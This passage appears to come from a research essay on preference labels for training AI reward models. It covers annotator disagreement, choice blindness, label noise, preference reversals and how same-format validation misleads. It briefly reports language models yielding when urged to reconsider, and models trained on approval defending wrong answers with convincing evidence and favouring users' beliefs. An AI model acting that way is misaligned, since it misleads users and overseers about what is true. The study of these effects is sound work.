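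The second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 vote right and guesses at random on the 3–2 splits. A good model could exceed it, because a narrow majority may still be partly predictable. The trained model got 60% of the 3–2 splits right, and a model that matched this and got every other vote right would score 0.81.

A split panel also doesn't show whether the designers are unsure or have firm but different tastes. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out firm factions by counting cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles were no more common than random voting would produce. But two camps with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles, since the larger camp would win every vote. Asking each designer again would be a more direct test, because people with firm tastes would repeat their answers.

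### Whom the developer hires

Labels can also depend on who judges. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison between responses from six language models. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons, counting a tie as a label. To avoid arbitrary rules for settling such splits, Jha focused on 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Crowdworkers and experts still gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

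Ordinary inconsistency may explain part of this. Suppose people reverse 14.6% of their answers at random, and take two pairs of annotators from the same pool, where the members of each pair agree with each other. The two pairs would still pick opposite winners 5.6% of the time. Jha does not report how often two such pairs from the same pool differ, so the share due to expertise is uncertain. That share could also be larger on the comparisons the analysis left out, which were probably harder.

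The two pools nevertheless ranked the six language models in the same order, because many disagreements cancelled out when averaged. But changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, more than the 0.8 points separating the closest two models. Jha estimates a 28% chance that changing the pool would reorder a six-model leaderboard, and an 86% chance for ten models spread over the same range.

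A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so its training labels may be unstable even when the leaderboard is stable. Jha trained no reward models but tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who reports how often a model agrees with people should therefore specify who those people were. A ceiling on agreement measured with crowdworkers may also not apply to experts.

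### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions whether annotators have stable preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to explain their choice presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

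Some participants defended the swapped response with apparent conviction. One had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to share the name "morning star" with Venus. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised its accuracy. Overall, 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped response, while 34.5% drew on the response the person had originally chosen. Most of the others were too vague to classify.

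Participants who failed to notice a swap may still have had a stable preference. The explanation page showed only one response, so they had to remember the text they had picked. They might have picked it again if they had seen the pair again, but Wu leaves retesting to future work. The explanations that matched the original choice suggest that at least some of the preference survived. But Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced what they chose later. An ordinary annotation platform records the original click and does not swap anything, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The repeated choices in the conjoint and kidney studies are better evidence on that.

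Replacing annotators with AI judges would not remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. One model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer gave no reasons for the choice. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

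To measure how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu trained two small models on 160,800 human-labelled pairs after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the gap in the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one.

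This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Suppose people choose response A over B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 74% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.05, but A still has the higher score. Random reversals mainly make the model less confident, so log loss and calibration would detect this damage better than accuracy would.

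Errors in the test labels also make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of this dataset and infers from this that 10–15% of it is noise. Under the reversal model, 63% agreement between two equally noisy judges would imply an e of about 24%. The factor 1 − 2e would then be about 0.51, so the measured drop would be about half the true one, and the observed 4.5 points would correspond to a true drop of nearly 9.

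The damage also depends on which pairs are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Real annotators also make most of their reversals on close pairs, but an annotator who is merely unsure would still get about half of them right. Wu reversed all of the close pairs, which teaches a model the opposite order, so real inconsistency probably does less damage than it did in that experiment.

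Wu finally used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, even though the scores the corrupted models gave the chosen responses kept rising with the number of candidates. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, so the result shows how far the corrupted models departed from that model, not how people would have rated the chosen responses.

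### Consistent answers can still be distorted

Retest agreement measures random error but misses any consistent bias that the format produces, such as a preference for the longer of two poems shown side by side. An annotator who always chose the longer poem would have 100% retest agreement, so e would be zero and the formula would leave the model's accuracy unchanged.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent while judging a different quality. Using a panel would at least reveal that they disagree. But if the side-by-side format pushes everyone towards longer poems, agreement between annotators will rise along with retest agreement, and the human ceiling will look higher.

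Correcting 72% to 81% therefore improves only the estimate of how well the model predicts side-by-side choices.

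## Laboratory experiments on how the question changes the answer

People attend mainly to the prize when they put a price on a gamble, but mainly to the chance of winning when they choose between gambles or rate them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used this difference to design pairs of gambles that people would rank in opposite orders depending on the question. A preference reversal occurs when two response formats produce opposite rankings of the same two options.

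### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In one of their pairs, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets paid almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the two bets in each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

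The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. After choosing the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher in 83% of cases, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. After choosing the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher in only 6% of cases.

Random errors could produce some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by supposing that the same share of people truly favoured the safer bet in both tasks, and that people misreported their preference at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No such rates fitted the data. But this rejection is less decisive than it looks, because the choices split almost evenly. If the students had chosen by coin flip and priced consistently, 44% of their answers would have combined a choice of the safer bet with a higher price for the long shot, close to the actual 42.5%. The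 choices weren't entirely random, since students priced the safer bet higher 17% of the time when they had chosen it and 6% of the time when they had chosen the long shot. Students also described their preferences as fairly strong, and no weaker when they reversed.

Later results are harder to attribute to chance. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes a study in which 71% of people chose an 8/9 chance of $4 over a 1/9 chance of $40, while 67% priced the $40 bet higher. Random reversals of the kind modelled in the previous section can shrink these majorities but cannot make most people favor one bet when choosing and the other when pricing.

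Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran the experiment with 14 students who played the bets for real money. Each student named a selling price, and a roulette wheel then set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold at the offer, and otherwise played the bet. Students did best by naming their true value, because the stated price affected only whether the sale happened. Although these students saw every bet three times and received long instructions, they still reversed in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet, compared with 11% in the other direction.

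The experimenter then told 11 of them that their answers conflicted and pressed them to change. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. Three more did so after he showed how he could keep taking their points by trading the two bets back and forth at the prices they had named. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected their feelings.

Tversky concludes that people often have no definite preference until someone asks, and then construct one with whatever method suits the question. The interviews fit this view, although nine students eventually agreed that something needed correcting. Constructed preferences can still be orderly, and people need no special method to prefer $4 to $3. The difficulty arises when each option is better in one respect and a person has to decide how much of one good to give up for another.

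### Incentives, practice and the price question

Economists had reason to doubt these results, which came mostly from students answering hypothetical questions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2012, a reprint of work from 1979), Grether and Plott tried to remove the effect by paying people according to their decisions and varying the procedure, but the reversals persisted. They were more frequent with incentives, although economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also reported reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

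Some of the effect comes from how experimenters ask for a price. In a second experiment in the 1971 paper, students named the most they would pay to play each bet instead of the least they would accept to sell it. Their average price for a long shot was 4 cents below its average payout, whereas sellers in the first experiment had asked for $3.56 more than the average payout. Reversals after choosing the safer bet fell from 83% to 51%, and reversals after choosing the long shot rose from 6% to 27%. The two experiments used different bets, so the wording of the price question may not explain the whole change.

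Practice also affects preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) compared market and non-market settings and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James (2015) note that this reduced the number of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as random error would produce. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of response format and random choice. This seems right, since noise alone cannot explain why the two formats produce opposite majorities, and a format effect alone cannot explain reversals in the unexpected direction. An annotator who judges each AI response once, without market feedback, is more like the people in the original experiments than like an experienced trader.

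### Why long shots get high prices

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested which answer caused the reversal by adding a sum of cash to each pair of bets. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then lets her choose between each bet and $4.50.

- If she takes $4.50 over the long shot, her price of $6 was too high.
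- If she takes the safer bet over $4.50, her price of $3 was too low.
- If she does neither, her choices go round in a circle: the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over the safer bet.

Most reversals came from overpricing the long shot. Circular choices and underpricing the safer bet each accounted for less than 10%. This counts against theories that explain reversals by giving up the assumption that preferences are consistent from one choice to the next.

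In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize influences a price more than it influences a choice. When they replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The remaining reversals are consistent with this explanation, because people can convert a holiday into dollars with some effort.

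The same thing happens when people predict facts. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 students the previous year's market value of 12 companies, in dollars, and each company's rank by profit. Half the students predicted the next year's market value in dollars, and half predicted each company's rank by market value. Both kinds of prediction should put the companies in the same order. But when one company in a pair had the higher past value and the other had the better profit rank, students predicting dollars put the company with the higher past value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students predicting ranks.

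The effect also appears when people make a choice instead of giving a number. In another study, students saw pairs of pupils, one with a better grade in one course and the other with a better class rank in another. Students asked which pupil would get the higher grade in history picked the one with the better grade 56% of the time, while those asked which would rank higher in history picked that pupil 49% of the time. The gap is much smaller than in the company study, but both groups chose between the same two pupils, so the wording alone caused it.

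A further study presented people with the same 12 pairs of bets in four formats. In one matching task, participants stated what chance of winning $125 would be as attractive as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. The riskier bet in the original pair offered an 18/36 chance of winning $125, so an answer above 18/36 implied a preference for the safer bet. The table gives the share of responses that favoured the safer bet.

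| Response format | Small bets | Same bets with prizes about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 71% | 80% |
| Matching on the probability | 72% | 74% |
| Matching on the prize | 50% | 48% |
| Pricing each bet | 29% | 56% |

Under procedure invariance, all four figures in a column would be equal. The two kinds of matching differ only in which number is missing, yet their results are more than 20 points apart. Scale compatibility predicts that gap, because filling in a probability draws attention to probabilities. It also predicts that choice, which has no units, would fall between the two. But choice favours the safer bet about as much as matching on the probability does, so something else must be affecting the choices.

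### The prominence effect

Slovic and colleagues suggest that the missing influence is the prominence effect, the tendency for the more important attribute to count for more in choice than in matching. In their 1988 work on contingent weighting, Tversky and colleagues illustrated it with a problem about road deaths. One safety programme would cut annual deaths from 600 to 500 for $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Of the people who chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants did a matching task, filling in a missing number to make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

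The larger programme costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 for each extra life. People who fill in a missing cost have to put a price on a life, and most of them set it below that figure. People who choose between the programmes can avoid the calculation by reasoning that lives matter more than money, which is also easy to defend to others.

The effect has held up in a recent and larger test. Persson and colleagues (2022), in *The Prominence Effect in Health-Care Priority Setting*, asked 1,348 people to act as policy makers. Participants first adjusted pairs of treatments, one with a lower health risk and the other with a lower cost, until they considered the two equally good. They then chose between them. If they had been indifferent, their choices should have split roughly evenly, but members of the public picked the treatment with the lower health risk 92% of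 the time, and health-care experts 84% of the time. As usual with choices, these percentages measure how consistently people favoured health, not how strongly.

Ratings can also show the prominence effect. Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that ratings favoured the option with the better important attribute less often than choices did, but more often than matching did. Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, had 32 students judge medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief. Students whose treatments had certain outcomes gave effectiveness 1.85 times the weight of pain relief in matching, and 4.25 times when they rated each treatment alone. In a second group, whose treatments worked in only a quarter of cases, the ratio rose from 1.52 to 2.32. Each group had only 16 people, and the comparison left out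 five of the 32, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But if people overweight the important attribute in both ratings and choices, agreement between the two is weak evidence that they weigh it as they would after working out the trade-off.

### Judging options together and alone

Choice also differs from rating and pricing in that the person sees both options at once. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants said he valued the long shot differently once he no longer had another bet to compare it with.

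Christopher Hsee tested this in 1996 without changing the response scale. Participants imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and said how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one.

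Both groups answered in dollars, so scale compatibility can't explain the reversal. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily judge the number of entries, which matters more than the cover to someone who wants to look things up.

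This predicts that separate evaluation will make little difference when people can easily judge every attribute. Slovic and colleagues found such a case with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but gave it the higher price only 25% of the time. When a new group rated each payment alone on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it, they rated the earlier payment higher 76% of the time. Their answers showed a reversal between choice and rating 11% of the time, compared with 52% between choice and pricing. The effect of judging an option alone therefore depends on whether the person needs a comparison to know what an attribute is worth.

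### Different weights or a different rule

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described these effects with a model called contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the response format. For a bet with probability p of winning an amount x and otherwise nothing, a simple version is

value = p × x^w

where w is the weight of the prize. An 8/9 chance of $4 and a 1/9 chance of $40 have equal value when w is about 0.90. Someone whose weight is 0.8 when choosing and 1.0 when pricing values the safer bet at 2.7 and the long shot at 2.1 in the choice, but at 3.6 and 4.4 in the pricing task. She therefore reverses. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman estimated these weights for 179 people, the prize had a higher weight in pricing than in choice for 87% of them.

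Contingent weighting describes how the weights change but doesn't explain why. Scale compatibility predicts that an attribute will get more weight when its units match those of the answer, and that this shift will shrink when the units no longer match. The task-goals account, which Fischer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, predicts that the important attribute will count for more when people are trying to tell options apart, as in choice, and for less when they are trying to make options equal, as in matching. It can therefore explain the prominence effect even when no attribute shares units with the answer, but it doesn't explain why matching on a probability and matching on a prize give different results.

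Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, argue that people see each probability and prize the same way whether they are pricing a gamble or rating it, but multiply the two to set a price and add them to give a rating. With adding, a high probability raises the rating even when the prize is tiny, so a near-certain $3 can get a higher rating than a slim chance of $56.70.

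To compare the theories, Mellers and colleagues combined six probabilities with six prizes and had separate groups of about 40 students rate the bets or say how much they would pay to play them. The prizes were $3, $5.40, $9.70, $17.50, $31.50 and $56.70, each about 1.8 times the one before. If only the weights differ between formats, changing the format multiplies the effect of every increase in the prize by the same factor, so an increase that has a larger effect than another on what students would pay must also have a larger effect on their ratings.

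The data broke this rule, because going from $3 to $9.70 counted for more than going from $17.50 to $56.70 in prices but for less in ratings. No change in the weight of the prize can produce that reversal, but a change from multiplying to adding can, because multiplication depends on ratios and addition on differences. The probabilities showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence against the simple weighting model, at least for average ratings and buying prices, but weaker evidence that each format has a fixed rule, because more people seemed to multiply when rating as well once Mellers and colleagues added zero and negative outcomes. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic also proposed a broader model in which the rule may change, and for bets like these the change-of-process theory is a special case of it. The broader model is consistent with these results but does not predict when the rule will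 change.

### Close calls and clear winners

Experimenters usually chose pairs with nearly equal average payouts, which makes reversals easy to produce. The bets in Mellers and colleagues' study also allowed comparisons of less evenly matched bets. Among 55 pairs with equal average payouts, the mean ratings and prices gave the expected reversal in 41% of pairs in one condition and 55% in the other. Among 170 pairs with unequal payouts, where one bet still had the better chance and the other the larger prize, the figures were 13% and 14%. When one option is better on every attribute, the explanations above give no reason to expect a reversal.

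However, reversals can occur even when average payouts differ greatly. A 17% chance of $56.70 pays more than three times as much on average as a 94% chance of $3. Yet 54% of students in the rating groups rated the $3 bet higher, while 89% of those in the pricing groups priced the $56.70 bet higher.

Students rated the same bets about 10 points higher on an 80-point scale when most of the other bets in the set were poor than when most were good. Prices barely changed, and the ranking of the bets was similar in both conditions. A difference in average rating between two batches may therefore reflect what else was in each batch, even when the ranking within a batch is reliable.

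### From two numbers to a long text

Almost all these experiments described each option with two numbers or short phrases, whereas a page of prose has many qualities that the reader has to find before weighing them.

The difference between joint and separate evaluation is the laboratory finding most likely to apply to human judgments of model answers. Suppose two answers about a medicine are equally fluent, but only one mentions a dangerous interaction with alcohol. Someone who reads only the other answer may not notice that anything is missing, but someone who reads both will see the difference. Rudeness or a spelling mistake is noticeable either way. Side-by-side choices should therefore give more weight to completeness than separate ratings do. The same may be true of length, which is also hard to judge from a single answer.

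The prominence effect could carry over to preference annotation where annotators agree on which quality matters most. If they think accuracy matters more than style, their choices may favour the accurate response more strongly than a careful trade-off would. But the laboratory participants could read the important attribute directly, while checking the accuracy of a long answer takes work, and an annotator in a hurry may choose based on whatever difference is easiest to see.

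Scale compatibility is less likely to matter for a rating from 1 to 7, because no quality of a poem is measured in those units. It is a greater risk when annotators put a price on responses that mention sums of money. The switch between adding and multiplying applies to bets with a probability and a prize, but it is plausible that people also read text differently depending on the question. An annotator choosing between two responses may look only for differences between them, while one rating a single response needs some other standard to judge it against.

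The reversal rates from these experiments do not carry over to judgments of AI responses. Researchers designed most of the gambles to produce reversals, and they often asked participants for selling prices, which AI developers seldom request. Researchers need to measure directly how often people's ratings of AI responses disagree with their choices between them.

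## A formal account of when same-format validation misleads

The gambling experiments show that a response format can shift most people's answers in the same direction. Simple algebra shows when this matters for validation, and how a model can score higher by learning the shift when it is tested in the same format it was trained on.

Suppose an annotator compares poem A with poem B in format f. Let d be the judged difference, which is positive if her answer favours A. It has three parts:

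d = u + b_f + e

The target difference u is how far A is ahead in the judgment the developer wants to predict, such as which poem the father would keep. The format component b_f is how far format f shifts the average answer about this pair away from u. The noise e makes the same person answer differently on another occasion, and it averages to zero over many repetitions. The equation assumes almost nothing, because b_f is whatever separates the average answer from the target. For simplicity, suppose annotators and users would give the same answers to the same question, so b_f contains only the effect of the format.

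Psychologists have long split test scores in a similar way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and argue that both produce systematic differences in scores. In one of their examples, which uses 1934 data on schoolchildren's character, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. The standard correction for the word test's unreliability raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. Most of what the two methods measured consistently was therefore specific to one method or the other.

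Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. By that standard, same-format accuracy is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity.

### What more data removes

As a developer collects more judgments in one format, the noise averages out but the format component stays, because it affects every judgment in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about stress among annotators. The effect of stress fades as the dataset grows if it pushes labels in random directions, but if it keeps pushing them in one direction, the reward model learns the shift, even when the annotators work independently. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, without evidence that stress has such an effect. The argument is stronger for formats, because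 a dataset normally uses the same format throughout, while annotators' stress varies.

A model can learn b_f only to the extent that b_f depends on something in the responses, such as poem length in the earlier example. When the model does learn b_f, a same-format test counts this as correct prediction.

A same-format test can still catch errors that people don't make in that format. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of responses that reward models pick up from their training data. On average, the features correlated +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A model that relies on such features would score worse against new human choices, because people don't favour them.

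### An invented example with three formats

Suppose format 1 is choice, format 2 is rating and format 3 is pricing. Across pairs of responses, the target difference u, the format component b_f and the noise e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Each format has its own component, independent of the others. The variance of u is 1, and b_f and e each have variance 0.5. These numbers are invented.

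Accuracy is the chance that the model's score difference and the judged difference have the same sign. SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* gives a formula from 1898 for the chance that two such variables with correlation ρ are both negative, which is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). They are equally likely to be both positive, so

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0 gives 50% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions* (Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock, 2001) shows that essentially the same relation holds for a wider family of distributions, so the formula does not depend on exact normality.

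Suppose a developer trains a model on so many choices that it learns u + b_1 exactly. Its score differences have variance 1.5 and new choices have variance 2. Both contain u and b_1, so their covariance is 1.5 and their correlation is 1.5/√(1.5 × 2), or 0.866. The arcsine of 0.866 is π/3, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 1/3, or 83.3%. Prices share only u with the model, so the correlation falls to 0.577 and the accuracy to 69.6%. On the target itself, the correlation is 0.816 and the accuracy is 80.4%.

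A second developer trains on choices and ratings together, and her model learns u plus the average of b_1 and b_2. Because the two components are independent, their average has a variance of 0.25, half the 0.5 of each component. The table also includes an ideal model that learns only u.

| What the model has learned | New choices (format 1) | Prices (format 3, unseen) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
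| Choices only: u + b_1 | 83.3% | 69.6% | 80.4% |
| Choices and ratings: u + average of b_1 and b_2 | 79.0% | 71.8% | 85.2% |
| Ideal: u | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |

The test on new choices ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order, while the test on prices ranks them correctly. A developer who picked the choices-only model for its 4.3-point lead on new choices would lose 4.8 points on the target.

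Correcting for human inconsistency makes the overestimate worse. Two choices by the same person about the same pair would agree 77% of the time, which is close to the retest agreement in the conjoint and kidney studies. The choices-only model has already reached the ceiling set by this inconsistency, since no model can predict the noise in new choices. The correction that Clayton and colleagues use for survey answers would raise the model's score from 83.3% to about 95%, even further from its true accuracy of 80.4% on the target.

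More choices still help a model that has not yet averaged out the noise. If its score for each pair were as noisy as a single judgment, it would get 77.0% on new choices and 75.0% on the target. If the score were only as noisy as an average of four judgments, it would get 81.3% and 78.7%. Same-format accuracy therefore rises with target accuracy when the only change is more data of the same kind. But choices alone cannot raise the model's target accuracy above 80.4%, while adding ratings raises it to 85.2%.

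The test on prices underestimates accuracy on the target, because prices contain their own noise and format component. It also needs more data. By the sample-size formula from Lee's work, about 760 choices would usually be enough to show the choices-only model ahead, but showing that it is behind would take about 2,900 price comparisons.

The unseen format also has to differ enough from the training format. If the correlation between b_1 and b_3 were above about 0.42 instead of zero, the choices-only model would score better on the prices too. A developer who tests a choice-trained model on ratings runs this risk, because the prominence effect appeared in both formats in the laboratory.

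### The same problem with attribute weights

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that answer A to a medical question is 1 point more accurate than answer B but 2 points less readable. People choosing between them give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and readability 0.2, as the prominence effect might lead them to. In the target judgment, they weight the two qualities equally.

choice: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4, which favours A

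target: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, which favours B

The target difference is −0.5 and the format component is +0.9. For any pair, the format component is 0.3 times the difference between A's lead in accuracy and its lead in readability, here 0.3 × (1 + 2). A reward model that can detect accuracy and readability can learn this rule as easily as anything else about the responses. It would prefer A, and validation against new choices in the same format would count that preference as correct.

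The two sets of weights produce different preferences only when the more accurate answer trails in readability by one to four times its lead in accuracy. If the differences in accuracy and readability were independent and equally variable, this would happen in about 17% of pairs. It never happens when one answer is better on both qualities, so a test set that pairs excellent answers with poor ones could miss the problem.

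A format may also change how people combine qualities, as Mellers and colleagues argued. The format component would then follow a more complicated rule, but a flexible network could still learn it.

The arithmetic doesn't show that equal weights are right. A doctor checking a dose might want accuracy to count for even more than 0.8. Campbell and Fiske point out that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure, since one tester may want to study what another treats as a nuisance. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to update their framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the problems that still limit the framework's use.

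### When a same-format test is enough

Same-format validation is sufficient if the model is meant to predict answers in that format. For example, a company might want to forecast votes on a public chatbot leaderboard, or a writing app might show users two drafts and let them pick one. In both cases the target is u + b_1, and the choices-only model is the best of the three. Removing the format component would make its predictions worse. The developer still has to check that the annotators resemble the users.

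It is also enough for the format component to be small compared with the differences between the responses. If its variance were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the choices-only model would get 93.0% on the target and the model trained on both formats 95.0%, so picking the wrong one would lower accuracy by only 2 points. Some methods assume that there is no format component. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up ratings with pairwise comparisons by assuming that each item has a single utility that generates both. This makes efficient use of a small budget, and if the assumption holds, either kind of answer can validate a model trained on the other. If it doesn't hold, the estimated utility mixes two format components.

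Whether the format component is small depends on which responses the developer compares. If the candidates in best-of-n selection were so similar that the variance of u fell to 0.25 while that of b_1 stayed at 0.5, the choices-only model's accuracy on the target would fall from 80.4% to 69.6%. The format component might shrink as well, since similar candidates may also be similar in length and style. But a component too small to matter when comparing a good answer with a bad one may still matter when comparing two good answers.

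A same-format test is most likely to mislead when the target is a different kind of judgment and the competing models have learned different amounts of the format component. This can easily happen when a developer tries to remove a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for making reward models depend less on length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered accuracy on human preferences, and the models failed more than twice as often on prompts where annotators favour longer responses. The methods did harm if those annotators favoured length because the prompts called for detail, but the lower accuracy could be a sign of success if they favoured it because the answers appeared side by side. The developer could not determine which explanation is right by collecting more choices in the same format.

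### A bias that every format shares

Some biases would appear in every format. We can represent them with a shared component c, also with a variance of 0.5, so that d = u + c + b_f + e. A model that has learned u + c scores 78.2% on choices, ratings and prices, while one that has learned only u scores 71.8%, so the biased model does better in both same-format and cross-format tests. On the target, however, the biased model scores 80.4% and the unbiased one 100%.

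Evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* provides two likely examples. Agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer, even when another response is more truthful. Training on human approval can also teach a language model to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, which raises people's approval of those answers but barely improves correctness. A person who finds a false argument convincing will probably choose it, rate it highly and offer a good price for it. If the target is what that person would prefer after learning the facts, only a test that includes fact-checking would reveal the error.

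*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that participants rated longer responses higher whether they read or heard them, but the effect was larger for text, with a coefficient of 4.92 against 3.52 for audio. The effect therefore has one part common to both presentations and another that depends on the presentation. However, the difference between the coefficients was only just statistically significant, and the study compared ways of presenting a response, not response formats. The common part may not be a bias, since longer responses may simply be more useful.

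Economists have the same difficulty with choices that depend on how someone presents the options. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) imagine that 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the default decides for the other 25%. If people who choose the same way under both policies get what they prefer, as Goldin and Reck assume, then between 40% and 65% of customers want to share their data. Goldin and Reck note that this assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both policies.

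The majority can choose wrongly in both formats even when everyone who chooses consistently chooses correctly. Suppose that 20 of 100 people prefer A and always choose it. The other 80 prefer B, but 40 of them wrongly choose A in the first format only, and the remaining 40 do so in the second only. Then 60 people choose A in each format, though 80 prefer B. Goldin and Reck prove that this can happen when a format doesn't push everyone in the same direction. A developer who has the same people answer in both formats would at least see that 80 of them changed their answers.

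### If there is no preference behind the answers

The equation assumes that the target difference exists before anyone asks about it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic shares Tversky's doubts about this. He thinks people often form preferences only when asked, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. In one experiment he describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a price on each. In 41% of cases, they chose the cleaner air but gave the computer the higher price. If people construct both answers on the spot, it is hard to say which one the format has distorted.

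However, the target can be a decision that people will actually face rather than a hidden preference. If a city is going to vote on a clean-air programme, the target is the vote; for a writing assistant that offers drafts, it could be the draft the user sends. Voters may well construct their preferences in the polling booth, and the ballot has its own format, but the developer can still check whether the model predicted the result. The format component is then the gap between the annotators' answers and that decision, and the developer can measure it without a theory of what people really want.

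This reply is weaker when the AI system influences the decision. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with an AI system helps form people's preferences, so the system may satisfy the preferences they express only because it has shaped them. A model that predicts which drafts users send could be accurate partly because the assistant has changed their taste. Decisions by people who haven't used the system would be a cleaner target, though these people may differ from regular users in other ways.

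Sometimes there is no particular decision to predict, as when a developer claims that a model has learned what people value in an answer. Agreement across formats then measures robustness. If people favour A in choices, ratings and prices, the result doesn't depend on which of those questions the developer asked. But this doesn't show that A is truly better, because the formats may share a bias. Disagreement doesn't show which format is wrong either. Slovic makes this point about gambles, where saying that people "overprice" the long shot doesn't show that their choices reveal their true preference. Averaging the formats doesn't identify the true preference either, since an average of three kinds of choice and one kind of price would mostly reflect choices.

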